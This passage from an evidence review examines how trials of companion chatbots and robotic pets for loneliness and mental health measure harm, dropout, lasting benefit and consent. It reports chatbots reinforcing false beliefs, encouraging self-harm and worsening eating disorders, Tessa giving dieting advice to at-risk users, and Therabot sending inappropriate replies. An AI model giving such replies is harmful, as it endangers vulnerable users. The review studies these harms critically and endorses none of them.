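All this research supports the idea that lonely people turn to chatbots. The best evidence that chatbots also make people lonelier comes from two randomised trials, one by Fréget and colleagues in France and one by Zhao and colleagues on giving up AI. It is therefore most likely that both are true and that chatbots have a small average effect on loneliness among ordinary users.

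None of this establishes what happens to isolated older people. The Tokyo robot trial is one of the few that counted their contacts with family and friends. It found no change, but its margin of error was wide enough to include a loss of about a fifth of those contacts.

To find out whether heavy use does harm, researchers could recruit people who already talk to a companion chatbot for more than an hour a day and randomly limit half of them to 20 minutes a day. If the people with the limit saw more of their friends and became less lonely, heavy use would probably be part of the problem. If they became more distressed and saw nobody new, the chatbot had probably been a comfort. This trial would be easier to justify than telling volunteers to use a chatbot for hours to see whether it hurts them.

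### Adverse events

An adverse event is any harm to a participant's health during a trial, whether or not the product caused it. Researchers routinely ask about adverse events in drug trials, but often don't in chatbot trials. Of the 39 trials in the review by Sohn and colleagues, 23 reported no systematic safety data. To collect such data, researchers ask every participant the same questions at fixed times. If they wait for complaints instead, they will hear least from participants who have stopped answering the trial's messages.

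A trial may therefore report no harms because the researchers never looked for any, and a trial that monitors harms closely can look more dangerous than one that doesn't. Staff stepped in 28 times during the Therabot trial, 15 times over a safety concern, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. That is about one intervention for every four of the 106 people assigned to Therabot, although several may have involved the same person. Most of these incidents would probably have gone unnoticed if staff hadn't been reading the conversations.

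The 13 corrections reflect faults in the product, and a buyer should ask whether the developer has fixed them. The 15 safety concerns may have had nothing to do with Therabot, since many of its users were already unwell. People on the waitlist may have had just as many crises, but nobody was reading their messages. To compare the groups fairly, researchers have to ask both about crises in the same way.

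Case reports can suggest which harms to ask about. *AI and mental health* (Petrova, 2026) describes an analysis of thousands of psychiatric patients' health records that found cases in which chatbots had reinforced false beliefs, encouraged self-harm or made eating disorders worse. An eating disorder charity withdrew its own chatbot, Tessa, after it gave users dieting advice. Health records can't show how common these harms are, because they include a case only if the patient mentions the chatbot and a clinician writes it down. They also don't show how many patients used a chatbot without trouble or were helped by one.

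### What a trial with no serious events rules out

Suppose a trial gives a chatbot to 100 people and none of them has a serious event, such as a suicide attempt. If each person's true risk is p, the chance that all 100 get through the trial without one is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰

A trial of this size has a 37 per cent chance of missing a harm that affects 1 per cent of users. That chance falls to about 5 per cent for a harm that affects 3 per cent of users. Statisticians usually use 5 per cent as the cutoff, so the trial rules out only risks above roughly 3 per cent.

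The same calculation for any number of people, n, gives a shortcut called the rule of three:

highest plausible risk ≈ 3 ÷ n

(The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.) The table applies the rule to the number of people assigned to a chatbot in several trials. It shows what each trial could have ruled out if it had checked everyone and found no serious events. The trials may not have met these conditions.

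| Trial | People assigned to a chatbot | Highest plausible risk | Possible events among 10,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatMind | 44 | 6.8% | 680 |
| Therabot | 106 | 2.8% | 280 |
| Kai | 336 | 0.9% | 90 |
| MIT and OpenAI | 981 | 0.3% | 30 |
| France, daily AI conversations | About 6,200 | 0.05% | 5 |

These are upper limits, and the true risk could be far lower or zero. But the absence of serious events among 100 volunteers should not reassure a health service planning to offer a chatbot to 10,000 patients, because that result is compatible with up to 300 serious events among those patients.

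The rule also assumes that everyone was followed to the end. If 20 of the 100 dropped out and their outcomes are unknown, n falls to 80 and the limit rises to 3.75 per cent. The missing 20 may also include the people who came to harm. The limit applies only to people like those in the trial, and only for the length of the trial. A four-week trial that excluded suicidal people gives no limit for suicidal patients who use the chatbot for a year.

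A trial large enough to record some serious events may still be far too small to show whether the chatbot made them more common. If 1 per cent of the comparison group has a crisis, a trial needs about 2,300 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of that risk. Few developers will run a trial of that size before launch. Pooling safety data from smaller trials would help only if they recorded the same events in the same way.

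### What a trial should record

Most of the gaps in this evidence exist because researchers never measured an outcome, or measured it only once. Measuring the five outcomes below would fill many of these gaps with little extra work.

| What to record | How to record it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional dependence | Questions about needing the product and feeling distressed without it, at the start, middle and end, alongside logged minutes of use | Whether heavy users are attached to the product or just find it handy |
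| Time with other people | Hours spent in person and number of calls in the past week, at the start as well as the end | Whether the product displaces human company |
| Help-seeking | Appointments made and missed, places on waiting lists given up, and symptoms at the time | Whether people give up treatment that they still need |
| Crises | Suicidal thoughts, self-harm, emergency visits and new false beliefs, at fixed times | Whether serious harm is more common with the product |
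| Distress when access ends | Mood, sleep and loneliness in the weeks after people lose the product | Whether stopping leaves people worse off than before they started |

Researchers need to ask the comparison group, as well as the chatbot users, about contacts, help-seeking and crises, and try hard to reach people who drop out. They also need to ask about dependence directly rather than infer it from minutes of use. A man who spends an hour a day getting help with crosswords may not miss the chatbot, while a widow who speaks to it for five minutes before bed may dread losing it.

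Besides averages, trials should report how many people in each group got clearly worse, using a threshold set in advance, such as a rise of 5 points on the PHQ-9 depression scale. If a chatbot made one user in ten lonelier by half a standard deviation and had no effect on the rest, the group's average loneliness would rise by only 0.05 standard deviations, which almost any trial would miss. The comparison group is essential because some people get worse in any month, with or without a chatbot. In the Kai trial, for instance, average anxiety rose on the waitlist.

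Distress when access ends is the easiest of the five to overlook, because most trials stop measuring at about the time people lose the product. Yuan and colleagues interviewed 18 companion chatbot users, some of whom had strong negative feelings about the prospect of losing their chatbot. One participant, whose partner had died, had made a girlfriend out of a celebrity character with a positive outlook like the partner's, and told her everything. In the Queensland trial, some care home residents were upset when an assistant took the robotic seal away after 15 minutes. Researchers could check for this distress by scheduling a break of a few days in the middle of a trial, while staff are still in touch with everyone and can give the product back to anyone who takes it badly.

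## How long a trial result holds

Most trials of companion AI end within three months, but a care home may keep a robotic seal for years, and a health service may offer a chatbot to everyone who joins its waiting list. A good early result can mislead either one if many participants dropped out or people lost interest once the product became familiar. Even a sound result may stop applying if the company changes the product.

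### When participants drop out

Attrition is the loss of participants before researchers measure the outcome. It distorts a trial's results most when more people leave one group than the other, because the groups may then no longer be alike.

Suppose a trial assigns 100 people to a chatbot and 100 to a waitlist. Forty people drop out of the chatbot group and 15 drop out of the waitlist group. Among those who finish, depression scores fall by 4 points in the chatbot group and 2 points in the waitlist group, so an analysis of only these people gives the chatbot a 2-point advantage.

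An intention-to-treat analysis keeps all 200 people in the groups to which the researchers assigned them, whether or not they used the product. If the people who dropped out did not change at all, the average improvements are

chatbot: (60 × 4 + 40 × 0) ÷ 100 = 2.4

waitlist: (85 × 2 + 15 × 0) ÷ 100 = 1.7

The advantage shrinks from 2.0 points to 0.7. Since nobody measured the people who left, careful researchers try several assumptions about them.

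| What happened to the dropouts | Chatbot group improves by | Waitlist improves by | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| They did as well as completers in their own group | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| They all improved by 2 points, like waitlist completers | 3.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| They did not change | 2.4 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| They all got worse by 2 points | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.2 |

The second row is plausible if people left because the chatbot bored them, since they would probably do about as well as people who never had it. The last row is more plausible if they left because they were getting worse.

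Intention-to-treat analysis works best when people who stop using the product still answer the questionnaires. If a woman deletes the app in week 2 but reports her symptoms in week 8, her score helps show what happens when a service offers the app to people like her. If she doesn't answer in week 8, the researchers have to estimate her score. Some carry her last score forward, as the Queensland team did in its trial of the robotic seal. Others use a statistical model and assume she did about as well as similar people who stayed in the trial, which is too optimistic if she left because the chatbot upset her.

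A trial described as intent-to-treat may still leave out people who dropped out. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an "intent-to-treat approach" in a study of Ash, a generative therapy chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where Hull and Zhang work. But the study included only people who had completed at least one follow-up questionnaire, so it left out anyone who gave up before then. Of the 29 trials of cognitive behavioural chatbots that Gong and colleagues reviewed, 16 didn't attempt an intent-to-treat analysis and counted only people who completed the trial.

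### How many people leave

*Attrition in Conversational Agent–Delivered Mental Health Interventions* (Jabir, Lin and colleagues, 2024) pooled 41 randomised trials and found that an average of 21.8 per cent of people assigned to a chatbot dropped out (confidence interval 16.7 to 27.4). The average was 18 per cent in trials of up to eight weeks and 27 per cent in longer ones. Dropout in individual trials ranged from zero to 71 per cent. Small trials with high dropout seemed to be missing from the published record, so the true average for short trials may be higher.

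People were also more likely to drop out of the chatbot group than the comparison group, with an odds ratio of 1.28. That is equivalent to roughly 22 dropouts per 100 chatbot users against 18 per 100 people in the comparison group. The paper calls the figure a log odds ratio but treats 1 as no difference, which makes sense only for an ordinary odds ratio. The dropout imbalance in the invented trial is therefore much larger than average.

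In the shorter trials, dropout was uneven between the groups when the comparison group was on a waitlist, but not when it had another activity. People on a waitlist have a good reason to stay because they get the product at the end. Uneven dropout is therefore a second weakness of waitlist trials, which also make treatments look better than a comparison with usual care would.

In the longer trials, about a fifth of participants dropped out of programmes with human support, compared with about a third of those using a chatbot alone. Jabir and colleagues therefore recommend adding human support. That may be good advice, but the trials also differed in other ways, and the gap in dropout was no longer significant when the team analysed short and long trials together.

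That review's search ended in June 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and 29 of the 41 programmes were scripted. A newer review of 79 trials of depression and anxiety apps, by Liu, Torous and colleagues, found similar losses. Attrition averaged 18 per cent at the end of treatment and 28 per cent at later follow-up, according to the abstract reposted in Lifeboat Foundation's *Uptake, Adherence, and Attrition in Clinical Trials of Depression and Anxiety Apps*. The reviewers consider this comparable to attrition in trials of face-to-face psychotherapy (about 17 per cent) and of drugs (15 to 30 per cent), according to HCPLive (2025). Dropout is therefore a reason to read chatbot trials carefully, but it doesn't mean that people dislike chatbots more than other treatments.

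Follow-up results also depend on who leaves the trial. In *Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being*, a trial with 285 participants, 18 per cent were missing at the one-month follow-up, significantly more of them from the chatbot group. The people who left had started with an average of 9.6 on the PHQ-9 depression scale, against 7.0 for those who stayed, and were more anxious too. An analysis of only the people who complete such a trial mostly describes those who were less ill to begin with. But Jabir and colleagues found no personal characteristic that reliably predicted dropout, so researchers have to compare the people who left with those who stayed in each trial.

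*Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention* tested the chatbot Wysa with patients waiting for talking therapy in London, but attrition weakened its evidence. The team screened 2,161 patients and invited 625, but only 76 entered the trial, and 30 of those were lost to follow-up over the 12 weeks. Depression scores improved by 2.6 points in both groups. With 46 people left, the trial could easily have missed a worthwhile benefit, and those 46 may have little in common with the other patients on the waiting list.

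### Dropout and use in the main trials

Leaving a trial is different from abandoning a product, so the table shows both where figures exist. The ChatMind row also shows that Kuta and colleagues randomised 185 people but included 147 in their analysis.

| Product and length of use | Missing from the results | Use of the product |
|---|---|---|
| BOCCO emo, 4 weeks | 5 of 73 (7%) | 5.5 exchanges a day on average |
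| Replika or word games, 3 weeks | 28 of 183 (15%) | 6.6 days a week in both groups |
| ChatMind, ChatGPT or questionnaires only, 3 weeks | 38 of 185 (21%) | 39% of ChatMind users and 62% of ChatGPT users completed all sessions |
| Kai, group therapy or waitlist, 12 weeks | 348 of 977 (36%) three months later | 61% of Kai users still active in week 12 |
| Wysa or usual waiting, 12 weeks | 30 of 76 (39%) | Problems with the chatbot reduced engagement |
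| PARO, switched-off PARO or usual care, 10 weeks | 206 of 415 (50%) on the staff questionnaire | About 26 of 30 sessions with the working seal |

High use in a trial often reflects what the researchers did to encourage it. In the Queensland trial, an assistant brought the seal to each resident. Guingrich and Graziano paid participants a bonus of up to $10 a week for using Replika or playing the word games every day, and warned them that they might have to leave the study if they did so on fewer than four days. A service that offers Replika without payments or warnings should not expect people to use it 6.6 days a week, as they did in the trial.

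Kai's users got automated reminders and academic credit for taking part, but the share using it fell from 100 per cent in week 1 to 83 per cent in week 4, 72 per cent in week 8 and 61 per cent in week 12. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless reports 12-week scores for all 977 students, and its account of the analysis describes no method for filling in missing answers. It would be unusual for every student to answer after so many had stopped using Kai, so a buyer should ask how many answered at week 12.

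At the three-month follow-up, about 64 or 65 per cent of each group answered. But among students who had started above the cut-off for anxiety, only 53 of 92 Kai users answered, compared with 68 of 96 in group therapy and 69 of 110 on the waitlist. Of those who answered, 51 per cent of Kai users were now below the cut-off, against 21 per cent in group therapy and 14 per cent on the waitlist.

On the harsh assumption that every missing student was still above the cutoff, the shares fall to 27 of 92 (29 per cent) for Kai, 14 of 96 (15 per cent) for group therapy and 10 of 110 (9 per cent) for the waitlist. Kai's lead shrinks a good deal but doesn't disappear, so attrition alone probably doesn't explain it.

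### Whether the benefit wears off

A novelty effect is a benefit or interest that fades as the product becomes familiar. To detect one, researchers have to measure both the group using the product and the comparison group several times. In a hypothetical trial, a robot group might score lower than a comparison group on a loneliness scale by 3 points in week 2, 2.5 in week 4, 1 in week 8 and 0.5 in week 12. The average advantage, 1.75 points, overstates the benefit remaining in week 12.

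Records of use help too, if they count everyone who was offered the product. Suppose 50 people talk to a robot for an hour a week and 50 others for ten minutes, an average of 35 minutes. If the second 50 give up, a seller can truthfully report that the average among "active users" has risen to 60 minutes, although nobody is using the robot more.

Without such encouragement, use can fall quickly. Schäfer, Krause and Köhler (2026), in *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance With a Large Language Model–Enabled Mental Health*, followed people who had found the chatbot Clare through online advertisements and could use it as much as they liked. Of 348 people who started using Clare, 53 met the study's criteria for staying engaged at four weeks and 21 at eight weeks. Calls and messages peaked in the first week. The criteria also required people to fill in questionnaires, so some of those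 who didn't meet them may have kept talking to Clare.

People kept using Ash for longer, though the sample left out those who quit earliest. Ninety-seven per cent used it in weeks 1 and 2, 84 per cent in weeks 3 and 4, 71 per cent in weeks 5 and 6, and 43 per cent in weeks 7 to 10. The last period was twice as long as the others, which gave people more time to be counted as users, so these figures understate the decline.

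People may stop using a therapy chatbot because they feel better, so falling use doesn't prove that the benefit has faded. Researchers can distinguish recovery from boredom by continuing to measure symptoms after people stop. With a companion robot, the simplest test is to take it away and measure loneliness again some weeks later. If the benefit remains, the robot may have changed something lasting, such as how often residents talk to one another. If the benefit disappears, the robot helped only while it was there, which may be enough for a care home that intends to keep it.

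Results for robots over several months are few and inconsistent. The Queensland trial of the seal showed no lasting benefit. In the much smaller Norwegian trial, a difference in agitation appeared only after the sessions had ended. The improvement among users of the Hyodol doll had faded by six months. This is consistent with a novelty effect, but without random assignment, a hard winter or a change in welfare visits could also explain it.

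The best check for companion chatbots is whether people keep using them once nobody asks them to. Four weeks after the Replika trial, Guingrich and Graziano asked participants whether they still used Replika or played the word games, for how long and why. They had predicted that Replika would be no more habit-forming than the games. This comparison is useful because the share of people who keep using Replika means little without knowing how many keep playing Wordle. In the Canadian student trial, only 14 per cent kept using the chatbot Sam once it was optional, so most participants had either lost interest within a fortnight or never had much.

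### How few trials last beyond three months

Trials of therapy chatbots have better follow-up than trials of companion chatbots, but it is still short. Therabot's advantage over its waitlist was just as large four weeks after the four-week treatment period ended. Three months after the Kai programme, users' anxiety was still 2.0 points lower than the waitlist's and their depression 1.8 points lower, but those figures cover only the students who answered. Some may also have kept using Kai, in which case the result shows a benefit from continued use rather than a lasting effect from 12 weeks of use.

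Across the trials that Gong and colleagues pooled, the average effect on depression was −0.55 at the end of treatment and −0.32 at follow-up. The effect on anxiety was −0.26 and then −0.19, which was no longer significant. The effect on depression was about two-fifths smaller at follow-up, but 27 trials contributed to the first figure and only nine to the second, so the difference may partly reflect which trials followed people up rather than the benefit wearing off.

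Very few trials can say anything about a longer period:

- In Jabir and colleagues' review, four of the 41 trials ran for more than about three months.
- In Gong and colleagues' review, four of the 29 trials followed people for at least three months after treatment, and only one of them reached six months.
- In Shao and colleagues' review of chatbots for students, the programmes lasted from about a week to 16 weeks.

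There is almost no trial evidence on whether companion AI leaves patients less depressed a year later. The short trials are still informative for someone who needs help during a ten-week wait for therapy, because the benefit only has to last until therapy starts.

### How Tessa changed after its trial

Tessa was a scripted chatbot for women aged 18 to 30 who were at risk of an eating disorder. It delivered Body Positive, a programme adapted from an older online course. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* describes an introduction and eight conversations on subjects such as the thin ideal, critical comments, exercise, healthy eating and bingeing. The introduction explained what to do in a crisis, and warned that no one was moderating the chat in real time and that the chatbot would sometimes say things that seemed off.

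Researchers tested this version in a randomised trial with 700 women. *Using Chatbot Technology to Improve Brazilian Adolescents' Body Image and Mental Health*, a paper about a different chatbot, says the trial found that Tessa reduced concerns about weight and shape and showed potential for preventing eating disorders. This was strong evidence for a modest product by the standards of this field. The National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, offered Tessa to the public.

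In the spring of 2023, the charity announced that it would close its helpline, which was run by staff and volunteers. Tessa then drew far more attention, although its designers had built it as a short prevention course, not a substitute for a helpline. At the end of May, an activist who had recovered from an eating disorder published conversations in which Tessa had advised her to lose weight by eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day and to weigh herself regularly. Such advice is common in diet plans but can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. The charity took Tessa offline within days.

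The advice did not come from the script the researchers had tested. Cass, the company that ran Tessa, had added generative AI to its system, so the chatbot could compose answers to questions outside the eight conversations. Cass said its contract allowed the change, while the charity said it had not known about it.

The trial correctly showed that eight scripted conversations helped young women at risk of an eating disorder. It did not test a chatbot that could improvise, or include people who already had an eating disorder and were looking for a helpline. The product, its users and its purpose all changed while the name stayed the same, so a buyer who checked only whether "Tessa" had passed a trial would have missed these changes.

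A script makes such changes easier to catch, because a clinician can compare the current text with the tested text line by line. JEM, a newer chatbot for people with body image and eating concerns, is also scripted. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* (Sharp, Marini and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of its users during its first six months in public use, which followed earlier studies in a research setting. A survey can't establish that JEM works, but it can show whether ordinary users run into problems that the research volunteers did not.

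### Why a new model needs new evidence

Generative chatbots change more often than Tessa did, and usually less visibly. Users' experience depends on the language model, the developer's instructions to it, its memory of earlier chats, the safety filters and any staff who monitor the conversations. A company can change any of these overnight without renaming the product.

Trials take so long that the tested version is often out of date when the results appear. People in the Clare study used the chatbot between November 2023 and April 2024, and the paper came out in November 2026. Schäfer and colleagues at least give the dates, name the model family (Llama) and report that updates during the study did not change the model, the therapeutic content or the safeguards. Their results describe one identifiable version, though buyers probably can't get it today.

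Greater capability doesn't ensure a better outcome for the user, so an old trial doesn't set a minimum for how well newer models will do, though developers may argue that it does. Sam's empathy, for instance, did not make students any less lonely than a one-sentence journal did. A 2026 model may well follow a long conversation better than a 2024 model and notice a veiled reference to suicide that the older one missed. But if it is also more engaging, it might keep people up at night or make them more dependent on it, and if it agrees more readily, it might reinforce a false belief.

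Comparisons between older and newer kinds of chatbot don't show steady improvement either. In Gong and colleagues' review, scripted chatbots reduced depression by 0.59 standard deviations and AI-based ones by 0.52, which was not a significant difference, though the review urges developers to move from rigid scripts to large language models. In Jabir and colleagues' review, AI-based chatbots had lower dropout rates than scripted ones in short trials (13 against 22 per cent) and higher rates in long trials (37 against 25 per cent), but neither difference was significant. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions*, by Huang, Li and colleagues, found no significant difference in completion between types of AI chatbot across 11 trials. These comparisons are weak, because the trials also differed in their participants and programmes, and few tested a recent model.

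The same uncertainty applies to bad results. If a 2024 chatbot failed to relieve loneliness or gave dangerous advice in a trial, its successor won't necessarily do the same, but the developer should be able to show that it has fixed the problem.

Randomly assigning users to the old or new version is the most direct way to learn what an update does. Woebot's makers did this in 2023 to compare scripted and generative versions. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in symptoms would take about 400 people in each group, plus extra to allow for dropout. That is a large trial for a university, but a company with a million users could recruit enough people in a few days, before releasing the update to everyone else.

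## Who can consent and who is left out of trials

Some of the people who might benefit most from companion AI can't give ordinary consent to a trial. A woman with advanced dementia, for example, may enjoy stroking a robotic seal but be unable to follow an explanation of a randomised trial. If researchers don't find another way to include people like her, the trial won't show how the robot affects them.

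### Capacity, proxies and assent

Decision-making capacity is the ability to make a particular decision when it has to be made. Under the Mental Capacity Act in England and Wales, people lack capacity if an impairment of the mind or brain stops them from understanding the relevant information, remembering it for long enough, weighing it up or communicating a choice. A diagnosis of dementia doesn't by itself mean that someone lacks capacity. A resident with dementia may be able to decide whether to hold a robotic seal this afternoon but not whether to join a ten-week study with random assignment and filming.

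When someone can't decide whether to join a trial, researchers usually ask a proxy, such as a daughter or a legal guardian. The proxy should choose what the person would have wanted. Researchers also look for assent, which is agreement from a person who lacks the legal capacity to consent. Assent doesn't replace the proxy's permission, but a refusal should count even if the proxy has signed. People who speak little may refuse by turning away, pushing a robot off their lap or becoming tense, so staff who know them have to watch for these signs.

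Inoue and colleagues compared weekly and three-times-weekly sessions with the robotic seal PARO in Japanese group homes, and followed most of this procedure. Families or guardians signed the consent forms, and the team asked residents to agree verbally whenever possible. Staff reported which residents disliked animals or soft toys. They then watched how the others reacted to the seal and left out anyone who showed aversion to it. On the day of each session, several staff members checked that residents were well and willing to join in.

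The daily check matters because a resident who enjoyed the seal on Monday may not want it on Friday. The seal also sat on a table in the common room, so residents could refuse by ignoring it. But leaving out people who disliked the seal means the results apply only to those who tolerate it. The paper ends by stating that all participants gave informed consent, although it also describes relatives signing for them. The methods section is the better guide to who agreed to what.

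*Social robotics to support older people with dementia* (Bevilacqua, Maranesi and colleagues, 2023) describes a planned trial of PARO, a robotic seal, at an Alzheimer's day centre in Ancona, Italy. Both the patient and a relative would give signed consent. If a patient refused the seal, the operator would encourage them up to three times before abandoning the session. One reminder may help someone who has forgotten what the seal is, but by the third the operator may be overriding a refusal. The plan also counted the treatment as valid only if a participant completed at least 80 per cent of the sessions, which gives staff a reason to persist.

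### When chance assigns a whole care home

In a cluster trial, residents may be asked to join after their home has been assigned to a group. The Queensland trial worked this way, according to the protocol registered with ANZCTR. The team assigned homes to the working seal, the switched-off seal or usual care before managers approached residents or their proxies. People could agree to their home's assignment, but they could not choose among the three. Residents could leave at any time without giving a reason. They could also stop the sessions and still let the team measure them, which helps an intention-to-treat analysis.

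Asking residents for consent after their care homes have been assigned to a treatment can bias a trial. A manager who knows that the seal is coming may approach the residents who are fondest of animals, while a manager in a usual-care home has no reason to do so. The Queensland team tried to limit this bias by asking people to consent to the study as a whole rather than to a particular treatment. Inoue's team seems to have enrolled residents before assigning the homes, which reduces the risk further.

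Residents who decline to take part are still affected by the trial. They can refuse to touch a robot seal in the common room, but they can't easily avoid the room. Inoue's team made audio recordings of the sessions because it could not use cameras, and a recorder in a common room may pick up neighbours and visitors who never agreed to take part. A manager's agreement to let a home join a trial doesn't give researchers permission to record everyone who lives there.

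### Whether it is wrong to let someone think a robot is alive

The Queensland team told residents and relatives at recruitment that the study was about robotic animals. But when assistants handed over the seal, they followed a script that introduced it as "a companion animal" that could move and respond to touch and voice, and they did not mention that it was a robot. Someone who had forgotten the earlier conversation could easily have taken it for a living creature.

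Robert and Linda Sparrow argued in *In the hands of machines?* (2006) that this kind of comfort wrongs the person. People want a companion to care about them, not merely to feel as if one does, and a robot can't care about anyone. If someone is comforted because they believe the robot cares, they don't have what they wanted, and the people who gave them the robot have encouraged the mistake. On this view, the person can be wronged even if they are happier and never find out.

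In *Granny and the robots* (2012), Amanda and Noel Sharkey also worried about deception and about treating older people like children. They were less opposed to robots overall, and concluded that careful use could improve older people's lives if the benefits outweighed harms such as lost privacy and reduced human contact. Some professionals also worry about deception. One doctor quoted in *Ethical concerns with the use of intelligent assistive technology* felt that using robots meant somehow deceiving people.

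The argument applies most clearly to people who mistake the robot for an animal, so it matters what residents believe. For *Robotic misinformation in dementia care* (2024), Persson, Thunman and colleagues spent about 100 hours in five Swedish dementia care homes that used robotic cats and dogs. Some residents treated the robots as alive. One woman asked a robotic cat whether it was hungry, and another invited one to sleep in her bed. Others seemed to know that the robots weren't real and enjoyed them anyway. A man called Harry noticed that the cat only stared straight ahead, and he said such cats were "not mobile, but they're still great".

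This study can't show how common each belief is, because the team chose homes that already used the robots and often had to infer what people believed from how they behaved. Someone who talks tenderly to a robotic cat may not think it is alive, since people also talk to dolls and cars. But the study does show that people can enjoy the robots without holding a false belief about them. If Harry knows what the cat is and likes it, he hasn't been deceived, which weakens the argument as a case against all robotic pets.

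Defenders of robotic pets also compare them with dolls, which some care homes already give to people with dementia. *The doll therapy as a first line treatment* reports a randomised trial of dolls in two Italian nursing homes, where proxies consented for residents with impaired capacity. If a home may let a resident cradle a doll as if it were a baby, it seems inconsistent to forbid a robotic cat. But the comparison has limits, because a doll doesn't normally cry for attention. In one Swedish home, a woman heard the robotic cat meowing and worried that it was hungry or in pain. After staff turned off the sound, she enjoyed stroking the cat.

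In the Queensland trial, the robot seal was not clearly more calming switched on than switched off, so a care home may lose little by using a quieter object that is less likely to mislead or worry anyone.

The strongest reply to the Sparrows is that comfort matters a great deal to someone who can no longer keep track of what is real. Correcting a contented resident every few minutes could repeatedly distress her and leave her no better informed. Koh, Vandemeulebroucke and colleagues (2023) interviewed 22 care professionals and managers from Irish nursing homes for *The ethics of pet robots in dementia care settings*. Interviewees said robots could calm residents, cheer them up and give them company. But only seven had used a robotic pet with residents, and staff approval doesn't show that residents would accept being misled.

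A care worker told Persson's team about a case that shows the risk of relying on comfort alone. A worker told a resident called Dora that a cat was a robot. Dora stroked it for a while, then noticed its odd plastic ears and suggested taking it to a vet, and the worker played along. When Dora looked more closely and realised it wasn't real, she was upset and asked why the worker was tricking her. Telling her once had not been enough, and agreeing about the vet had probably made the discovery worse.

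Letting someone enjoy a robotic cat without interruption is easier to defend than giving a false answer to a sincere question. Staff can sometimes answer truthfully without bluntly correcting the person. When a Swedish resident asked the cat if it wanted food, the care worker replied that it didn't eat, which was true and addressed her worry. Another resident, Eva, rejected the cat as "too childish". Her refusal involved no false belief, and respecting it meant leaving the cat on the table.

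In *Evaluating a co-developed pet robot intervention and implementation for residents with dementia* (Koh, Carroll and colleagues, 2026), staff in an Australian care home gave residents more say by bringing two kinds of robotic pet to each session and letting them choose. Residents chose cats and dogs, but never the bird. One woman who usually preferred dogs picked the cat, which her family might not have predicted. The study was very small, but offering a choice takes little effort and makes it easier to notice when someone wants neither pet.

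### What people should know about who is listening

People may also be mistaken about who they are talking to. Someone using the tabletop robot BOCCO emo may assume that only a machine is listening. Participants in the Tokyo trial seem to have known that human operators wrote the replies, since some said this made the conversations feel more genuine. But a person with memory problems might need frequent reminders that strangers hear what they tell the robot.

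A person in crisis who wrongly believes that a clinician is watching may wait for help that isn't coming. Even in the Therabot trial, staff saw the chatbot's replies only after it had sent them. A seller who describes a chatbot as "monitored" should explain who reads the messages, how soon, and what that person can do at night or on weekends.

Disclosure and consent can easily become confused, as they did at the peer support service Koko. In January 2023, its co-founder Rob Morris announced that Koko had used OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to help provide emotional support to about 4,000 people. The AI drafted replies, which human helpers could send, edit or ignore. Morris said that recipients rated the AI-assisted messages more highly than messages people had written alone, and that replies arrived faster. But he said the messages stopped working once people learned that a machine had helped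 write them, and Koko withdrew the feature.

Many people took the announcement to mean that Koko had experimented on distressed people without their knowledge. Morris replied that helpers had chosen to use the feature and that the messages were labelled as written with a bot's help. Critics still objected that recipients had not agreed to take part in research and that no independent ethics committee had reviewed the plan. People can learn from a label how a reply was written, but to consent to an experiment they also need to know about it beforehand and be able to get help without taking part.

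Koko's announcement did not report a controlled trial, so it is weak evidence that disclosure makes a supportive message less helpful. If disclosure does have this effect, a trial that conceals the AI's role will overestimate the benefit of a service that discloses it. Researchers should therefore give participants the same disclosure that ordinary users will get.

### Recordings and losing the device

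Trial participants may have to give up a good deal of privacy. The Queensland team planned to film each participant for a total of two and a half hours and have them wear an armband that tracked sleep and steps for several 24-hour periods. Bevilacqua's team planned to film patients with the seal and analyse their facial expressions with software. A relative who agrees to "sessions with a robotic seal" on a patient's behalf may not realise that the sessions will be filmed.

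Murayama and Takase did not analyse what participants and operators said to each other, because the conversations were personal. This was a considerate way to protect privacy, but nobody can tell from the trial which kinds of reply helped. Researchers could ask for separate permission to study the conversations, so that people who refuse can still use the robot.

People should also know from the start when they will lose the product. One 77-year-old woman in the Tokyo trial had recently lost her husband and found the robot's daily conversations encouraging. Participants answered the final questionnaire when staff collected the robots, so the trial did not record how she or anyone else felt in the weeks afterward.

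A product can also stop working because the company behind it fails. In December 2024, Embodied, the maker of Moxie, a talking robot for children, announced that it was closing and that the robots would not work without its servers. It later released software that let owners with some technical skill keep their robots running. Before consenting, a family should know whether the device works without the company and who will help if it stops.

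Sharing a robot can also cause problems. Koh and colleagues' Irish interviews include an account of a resident who became so possessive of a robotic pet that nobody else could hold it, and staff tried to get more. A home that borrows one robot for a trial should plan for this before giving it to residents.

### Who the trials left out

Trials often exclude people for good reasons, but those people may be the ones a service most wants to help. *Use of a Therapeutic, Socially Assistive Pet Robot (PARO) in Improving Mood* (Yu, Hui and colleagues, 2015) describes a planned trial in Hong Kong for people with mild to moderate dementia. The trial excluded anyone who scored 2 or more on any item of the Cohen-Mansfield agitation scale, so even occasional agitated behaviour ruled a person out. This may have suited a study of mood and communication, but the results can't show whether PARO, a robotic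 seal, calms agitated people.

The table shows some of the exclusions and recruitment methods in the main trials.

| Exclusion or recruitment method | Trial | People missing as a result |
|---|---|---|
| No suicidal or psychotic students | Kai | Some of the most unwell people waiting for therapy |
| Nobody in psychiatric treatment | ChatMind and ChatGPT | Patients who would use a chatbot alongside treatment |
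| Nobody with a cognitive or physical impairment | BOCCO emo | Frail older people living alone |
| Nobody with comprehension difficulties, sensory disabilities or severe uncontrolled behavioural symptoms | PARO in Ancona | Many people with more advanced dementia |
| Nobody with a serious mental illness, a terminal illness or unrelieved pain | PARO in Queensland | Residents with several severe conditions |
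| Adults only | Therabot, Replika, and the MIT and OpenAI trial | Children and teenagers |
| Recruitment through social media advertisements or a wellbeing app | Therabot; ChatMind and ChatGPT | People who rarely go online or lack digital skills |
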